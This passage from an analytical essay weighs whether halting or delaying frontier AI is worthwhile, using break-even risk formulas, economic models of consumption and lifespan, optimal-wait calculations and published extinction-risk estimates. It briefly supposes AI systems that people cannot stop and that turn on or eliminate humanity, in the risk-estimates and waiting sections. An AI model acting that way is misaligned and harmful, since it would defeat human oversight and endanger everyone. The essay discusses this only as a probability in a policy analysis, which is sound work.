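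Other participants in the debate thought tyranny very unlikely. Zach Stein-Perlman expected people and governments to abandon the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Alexander pointed out that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them. He doubted that voters who dislike AI would support a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Manheim added that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly worked without creating a world government.

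Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that political units have grown larger throughout history. These facts show that oppressive governments are common, but not that democracies would become oppressive to enforce a ban on AI.

The enforcement a ban needs will depend on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model. As long as this takes a large data centre, inspectors can monitor a limited number of buildings and chip factories, much as they do nuclear sites, and most people will never notice. If anyone could train a dangerous model on a home computer, governments would have to monitor ordinary people or let the ban fail. Alexander estimates that a well-run slowdown could postpone that choice for 20 to 50 years.

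When the choice came, most democracies would probably let the ban fail, as Stein-Perlman expects. They would be more likely to choose surveillance if an AI had recently killed a great many people. Surveillance would also be cheaper than it used to be. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people, while existing AI models can read messages and analyse video with very few staff. A halt that kept those models in use would leave governments with the tools for a police state, even if enforcing the halt didn't require one.

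## How high AI risk must be for a halt or a delay to be worth it

Three numbers decide whether a permanent halt is better than building frontier AI now. Let p be the chance that building it ends in catastrophe, c the chance of catastrophe under the halt, and v the value of a halted world that survives, as a fraction of the value of a future in which AI goes well. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, building now is worth 1 − p on average and the halt is worth (1 − c) · v. The halt is better when

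p > 1 − (1 − c) · v

Here p has to include any wars and pandemics that AI fails to prevent. Otherwise those dangers would count only against the halt.

| Value of a halted world that survives (v) | Break-even AI risk if c = 5% | Break-even AI risk if c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as a successful AI future) | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 95% |

Someone who expects life without stronger AI to be just as good as life with it only needs to compare how dangerous the two worlds are. But someone who expects it to be half as good should prefer a permanent halt only if the risk from AI is above 50%, even if the halted world is almost perfectly safe.

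The formula multiplies v by the chance of survival, 1 − c, so halving either has the same effect. But people disagree far more about v than about 1 − c. Even on Alexander's 2023 estimate, a halted world has nearly an even chance of avoiding ruin or steep decline for a century, so 1 − c lies between about a half and one. A longtermist may put v at a billionth, while someone who likes the world as it is may put v above 1 and prefer a halt even to perfectly safe AI.

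Rearranging the formula shows that a halt is worthwhile only if v is at least (1 − p)/(1 − c). With c at 5%, a person who puts AI risk at 20% should want a permanent halt only if the halted world would be at least 84% as good as success. The threshold falls to 53% at an AI risk of 50%, and to 11% at 90%. If AI risk is 20% and c is 50%, the halted world would have to be at least 1.6 times as good as success.

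### How much a richer future is worth

One way to estimate v is from how much people value income and staying alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. His answer is the formula above with c set to zero, because in his model a world without AI survives and keeps growing by 2% a year.

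How high AI risk must be to justify a halt or a delay depends mostly on risk aversion. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling. People near that ceiling gain little from more wealth but would still lose a great deal by dying.

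Jones starts from a standard estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. With γ at 2, well-being is then 7 − 1/C, where C is consumption relative to today's American average. The average American's well-being is now 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If incomes would otherwise stay where they are, v is 6/7 and the break-even risk is one in seven, or 14%. But Jones assumes that incomes would also grow without AI, which brings people closer to 7 and halves the break-even risk to 7%.

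In this model, a halt that ended all growth immediately would raise the acceptable risk of extinction only from 7% to 14%, so stagnant incomes alone are a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk their lives.

| γ | Break-even risk if AI raises growth to 10% a year | If AI brings infinite wealth at once | If AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
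| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes a large difference to how much AI risk is worth accepting, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. Jones considers a fall in the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Bostrom gets a break-even risk of 97% by assuming a much larger fall.

In another version of Jones's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from another year of AI would then equal the gain. With γ at 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, they reach it after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold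 falls to five times yearly consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should stop immediately in both cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a similar method in *The Economics of p(doom)* and get a much stricter result. In their main case, γ is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and people discount the future by 3% a year. The highest extinction risk worth taking is then 0.28%, but it rises to about 45% if γ is 1.

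The 0.28% break-even risk depends on a doubtful assumption about how rich people are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the least a person needs to survive, and their results match a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. For a person who consumes $47,000 a year, this would be reasonable only if they could survive on about a dollar a year. If they need $1,000 a year, they consume 47 times the minimum, and the same formula gives a break-even risk of about 9%.

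Even people willing to accept a high risk should give up a lot of consumption to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with γ at 1, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction when AI takes over. A high break-even risk is therefore no reason to hurry if waiting would make AI safer.

Both papers leave out the chance, c, that a halted world destroys itself, and adding it changes the results a lot. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, Jones's v is about 0.95. If c is 5%, the break-even risk doubles from about 5% to about 10%, and if c is 50%, it rises to 52%. For someone who sees little value in extra wealth, c matters more than v.

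Jones also finds that caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, since extinction would then destroy more of what people value. Longtermists who oppose a permanent halt reach the opposite conclusion because their v depends mainly on how many people could ever live, which a ceiling on each person's well-being doesn't limit.

### How long to wait before building

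A delay that ends gives up much less than a permanent halt, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower AI risk. Suppose people wait and then build, and let b be the chance that something else destroys civilisation during the wait. Waiting improves the chance of survival only if it lowers AI risk from p to below

(p − b)/(1 − b)

Alexander's guesses in Astral Codex Ten put b at about 14% over thirty years. Waiting thirty years is therefore worth it only if it cuts a 20% AI risk to below 6.7%. His wider estimate of 44%, which includes other permanent losses such as rule by an abhorrent regime, would have to fall below about 35%.

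Under the wider estimate, the risk has to fall by about a fifth, from 44% to 35%, which makes waiting much easier to justify only if the wait also reduces the other losses. If safety research makes AIs less likely to turn on people but does nothing about dictators, the chance that AIs turn on people still has to fall from 20% to 6.7%.

If the AI risk p is smaller than b, the background risk during the wait, no amount of safety progress can justify waiting. With Alexander's figure for background risk, someone who puts AI risk at 5% would never improve the odds of survival by waiting thirty years. If b is only 1%, cutting AI risk from 5% to 4% is enough to justify the wait.

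If a delay might never end, AI risk has to fall further for the delay to be worth it, and how much further depends on v, the value of a permanently halted world. Suppose AI risk is 20%, b is 14%, and there is a 10% chance that people never lift a thirty-year halt. If v is 0.9, research has to lower AI risk to 6.3%. If v is 0.5, the risk has to fall to 1.9%, and if v is 0, even perfectly safe AI wouldn't make up for the delay.

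Nobody has to choose the length of the wait in advance. Let h be the hazard rate from everything except AI, and suppose research reduces AI risk at a rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−ht) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

One more year of waiting gains about r · p, the fall in AI risk. It costs about h · (1 − p), the chance that something else destroys a world that would have survived AI. People should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens at

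p = h/(r + h)

If waiting carries an existential risk of 0.5% a year (h) and AI risk falls by 5% a year (r), people should build once AI risk has fallen to about 9%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 16 years and raises the overall chance of survival from 80% to 84%. Waiting 30 years would give an 82% chance, which is still better than building now, but waiting more than about 39 years would be worse than building now.

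| Hazard rate without AI (h) | AI risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | build now | 16 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% a year | 79 years | 46 years | 18 years |
| 0.01% a year | 301 years | 92 years | 30 years |

The table gives the best wait when AI risk starts at 20%. At the lower hazard rates, survival alone would justify waiting longer than a human lifetime. Bostrom recommends much shorter waits because his stopping rule uses each person's own chance of dying instead of h.

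A government might also use its own hazard rate instead of humanity's. If its leaders see a 2% chance each year that an enemy destroys their country, and r is 5%, under the rule they would build once AI risk fell to 29%. Safety research could then backfire. A method that lowered AI risk from 40% to 25% might lead a frightened government to build when the rest of the world would be better off if it waited.

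All these waits depend on r, the rate at which the risk falls, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explores what r might be in a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months, and a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger in 2.9 months. If r were 5% a year, halving it would take 14 years. At Gan's rate, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be about 1.7 to 3 years, depending on which of the table's hazard rates applies.

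In the scenario, the lab does safety research first and then follows its original development path, at most a year late. Even if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The lab's computing power keeps growing during the delay, so it can then follow that path with a smaller share of its chips, leaving more of them for safety research. A halt that capped the supply of chips would remove this part of the benefit.

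Jones doesn't model safety research, though he accepts that delay may be best while that research is still reducing the risk. TomHoulden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to allow for a pause. In 2025, after correcting an error in his code, he found that some settings favour pausing.

### Published estimates of AI risk

The most widely quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question had no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey for extinction risk within 100 years.

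Critics of the researcher survey object to its wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and argued that such questions promote the idea that AI poses an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When another survey let AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, only 3% were most worried about existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harm that AI is already doing.

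The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a survey in May and June. AI experts were asked how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

| Who and when | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
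| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, mid-2026, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts, mid-2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% (median) |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
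| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | The first AIs that people can't stop want to eliminate humanity | 20% |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | That, or another permanent loss of human potential | 44% |

The Metaculus figure is from Growiec and Prettner, who also list individual estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Yudkowsky). Scher and colleagues quote Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%.

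Debate has done little to narrow the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The 2026 forecasts are the most useful for judging a halt because the same people estimated risks with and without rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which is roughly what a halt would have preserved a year or two ago. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk in that scenario to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is roughly 7% (medians don't combine exactly), compared with the experts' median of 15% when progress is rapid. With these numbers, a permanent halt is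 worthwhile if v is above 0.85/0.93, or about 0.91.

That view would be reasonable for someone who values extra wealth as Jones's model does with γ set to 2 and expects no great gain in lifespan, but not for a longtermist or anyone who expects AI to cure ageing. However, the forecasts are about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and most survivors could rebuild.

### What the formula leaves out

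The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad, but published estimates cover very different ones. If civilisation would recover from four-fifths of the catastrophes that make up c, a c of 50% is effectively 10%, and the break-even AI risk when v is 1 drops from 50% to 10%. Alexander's 2023 figure needs this kind of correction because it includes decline towards conditions like Venezuela's. His 44% may need one too, since life under a bad regime could still be worth something. If those other losses destroy only half the future's value, the 44% becomes 32%.

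Like Bostrom's model, Jones's treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Treating it as worse would lower the break-even risk.

An average v also leaves out differences between rich and poor. By Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average has 3 units of well-being instead of 6. If their income would otherwise never rise, they should accept a risk of up to 57% for infinite wealth, compared with 14% for the average American. The formula is unreliable for the very poorest people, because it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average. But the poor generally have more to gain, provided they receive a share of the new wealth and catch-up growth wouldn't have made them nearly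 as rich.

A favourable average outcome also does not give anyone the right to impose the risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble. Most of humanity would bear the risk without having given the consent that Häggström asks for. A halt has a similar problem, because not everyone who might have lived longer with AI would have agreed to give up that chance.

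The risks with and without AI are also connected. Hostile governments and careless companies make both worse, and some experts in the 2026 survey thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. This connection makes a delay slightly more attractive than the average p and c suggest, because the worlds most likely to destroy themselves during the wait are often those that would have mishandled AI anyway. It doesn't affect the choice between building now and never building, which depends only on those averages if v is fixed.

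A connection between p and v matters more. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. Suppose further development is equally likely to lead only to modest AI, with no risk and little benefit, or to superintelligence, with a 40% risk. The average risk is 20%, but all of the risk and nearly all of the benefit come from superintelligence. Anyone deciding whether to build it should therefore weigh the 40% risk against the much greater benefits it would bring if it went well.
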